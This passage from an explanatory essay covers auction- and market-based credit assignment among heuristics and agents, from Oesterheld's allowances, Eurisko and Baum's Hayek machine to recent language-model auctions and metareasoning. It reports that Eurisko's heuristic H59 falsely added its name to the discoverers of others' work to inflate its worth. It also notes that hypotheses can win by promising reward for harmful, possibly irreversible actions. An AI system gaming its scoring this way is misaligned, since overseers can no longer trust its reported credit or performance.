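Allowances cause another delay. In one scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in each round n after round i. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 13.7 over 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.0014 per round. But suppose a rival always bids 0.5, and hypothesis 10 recommends an option that always gives a reward of 1. Hypothesis 10 must accumulate more than 0.5 in allowances before it can win, which would take about 5 × 10²² rounds.

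Larger allowances shorten the wait. If hypothesis i receives 1/(√n × i²) in round n, hypothesis 10 could win after about 800 rounds, but the limit on overestimation over 10,000 rounds rises to about 0.032 per round. The theorems don't give a general rate at which good hypotheses gain control, so someone building such a system would have to choose the allowances by experiment.

Tests can also be dangerous, because the agent can find out that a promise is false only by doing what the hypothesis recommends. A hypothesis that keeps promising a high reward for a harmful action will eventually save enough to win the auction again. The theory treats the result of that action as one round with a low reward, but in practice it might be irreversible. Garrabrant's objection to exploration therefore applies here too.

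### Eurisko and credit theft

Decades before these theorems, Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program in which heuristics competed for influence. His earlier program, AM, used heuristics to explore mathematics. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. Lenat designed Eurisko to create and revise heuristics as well. George Johnson describes how Eurisko gave concepts worth scores of up to 1,000 and recorded what had created each one in a slot called "My Creator".

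Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat won the 1981 US championship with Eurisko's fleet of 96 ships, and he won again with Eurisko the next year.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It received credit for work that other heuristics had done, and the scoring system could not detect this.

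Lenat had to correct such mistakes in Eurisko. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, he left it running overnight and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising heuristics or adding new ones. This makes it hard to tell how much of the Traveller result came from Eurisko's own evaluation of its heuristics.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, makes it harder for agents to take credit for each other's work because they have to pay for control. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) tests it on Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Each agent is a simple rule with a bid and some money. The highest bidder buys control from the previous owner, makes its move and keeps any reward. It then sells control to the highest bidder in the next auction.

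For example, suppose one agent buys control for $20 and makes a useful move. A second agent sees that it can now finish the puzzle for a $100 reward, so it buys control from the first for $60. The first agent gains $40 although it never receives a reward directly, and the second also gains $40. If the first move had been bad, no other agent would have paid much for control. H59's trick would earn nothing here, since adding a name to a list doesn't bring in payments.

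*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to John Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade", in which winning agents also paid the previous winners. Baum added rules for introducing new agents and removing those that had run out of money.

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Durdanovic started with random computer code and produced a system that solved almost all random Blocks World problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic's system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. But both tasks were puzzles, in which a program can easily check whether it has succeeded.

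Chang and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason to expect such markets to work. In their auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. They showed that the best overall policy is then a Nash equilibrium, so no agent gains by bidding differently on its own. Their argument assumes that every agent has an exact copy, so the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives the full value of its work.

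### Auctions between language models

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, point out that exact copies of an agent would leave the winner with no profit, so nobody would have reason to enter an agent in the market. They also simulated a chain of translation tasks with a final reward of $1 to test what happens without competition. When only one agent could buy at some step, it bid almost nothing and kept most of the value that earlier agents had created. Those agents could no longer cover their costs, and the market collapsed.

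This is another form of credit theft, and the remedy here is competition. All the bidding methods that Gemp and colleagues tried succeeded when four slightly different agents competed at each step.

They then used auctions to coordinate language models on two kinds of question. One required information from separate collections of documents, including news and medical journals. The other, from HotpotQA, required combining facts from two of ten paragraphs. The table gives the success rates and the cost per question in US cents.

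| | Market of small models | One small model | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate collections | 73.4%, 0.102¢ | 48.4%, 0.035¢ | 78.8%, 1.060¢ |
| HotpotQA | 85.0%, 0.344¢ | 84.8%, 0.042¢ | 91.2%, 1.677¢ |

On the first task, the market came close to the larger model's accuracy at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it did no better than one small model and cost about eight times as much. The bidding method also mattered a lot. With PPO, a standard method for learning from rewards, the market's success rate on the first task was only 40.0%. The markets also relied on a central model to score how relevant each agent was, so the bidders didn't have to judge this themselves.

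In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent in their mathematics test could write only short outputs. Training raised the group's accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single model without this limit. The average over all runs was 43.9%, which is lower than the single model's accuracy.

On questions about company finances, the group averaged 52.5% and a single agent with every tool scored 45.0%. The group's average fell only to 48.0% without the auction, but to 26.0% when Qi and colleagues stopped replacing failed agents with amended versions. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to have come from generating better heuristics rather than from the way the agents competed for control.

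### Deciding how long to think

None of this yet tells an agent how much to think before it acts. Metareasoning addresses the question by estimating the value of a computation:

value = expected reward after computing − expected reward of acting now − cost of computing.

In the shortcut example, a right answer earns 10 points and running the full computation subtracts 3. On odd-numbered questions, where the shortcut earns 6 points on average, the computation is worth 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 point. An agent that knows only the shortcut's 80% average accuracy would value the computation at 10 − 8 − 3 = −1 and never run it.

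Choosing a heuristic becomes harder when the agent can think in stages. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and a quick check deducts half a point. The check has a 40% chance of raising the probability that the agent's guess is right from 60% to 90%, and a 60% chance of lowering it to 40%. If the agent had to answer straight after the check, it would earn an average of 9 points when the probability rose. When the probability fell, it would give the opposite answer and earn an average of 6. The overall average is 7.2, or 6.7 after the deduction. The check is therefore worth 0.7 points, because the agent would average 6 without it.

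This makes the full computation look better, since its value is 1. But the agent could run the check and then do the full computation only if the result is discouraging. That plan earns

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 7 − 0.5 = 7.3 points,

while running the full computation immediately earns 7. An agent that assesses each computation as if it had to act straight afterwards will miss the better plan, but the number of plans to compare grows quickly as it looks further ahead.

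The estimates in these calculations also come from heuristics, which could restart the regress of deliberation. An auction avoids this by scoring the estimates. A hypothesis could recommend the whole plan, starting with the check, and promise a reward of 0.73 on the scale from 0 to 1. If its estimates were wrong, it would lose money. This works only if the reward accounts for the time spent thinking. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues does not charge hypotheses for the time they take to bid, and it runs every active hypothesis before each decision.

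*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes one version of the Hayek machine in which every agent pays a small tax in proportion to the computation time it has used. A slow agent therefore has to earn more than a fast one to survive, although the tax doesn't determine how long to work on a particular problem.

Gemp and colleagues come closer to this in a test on difficult mathematics problems. Some agents bid to check or improve the current solution, while a submitter agent bids to hand it in. Work continues only if an agent bids more for another step than the submitter bids to stop. The difference between these bids estimates the value of further computation.

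The auction reached 74.8% accuracy with an average of 0.28 improvements per problem. Making two improvements every time gave 71.8%, and a language model told to decide when to continue reached 72.6% with an average of 0.24. The auction therefore learned to make improvements where they were most useful. But Gemp and colleagues measured effort by the number of improvements, so these figures don't include the computation used for bidding.
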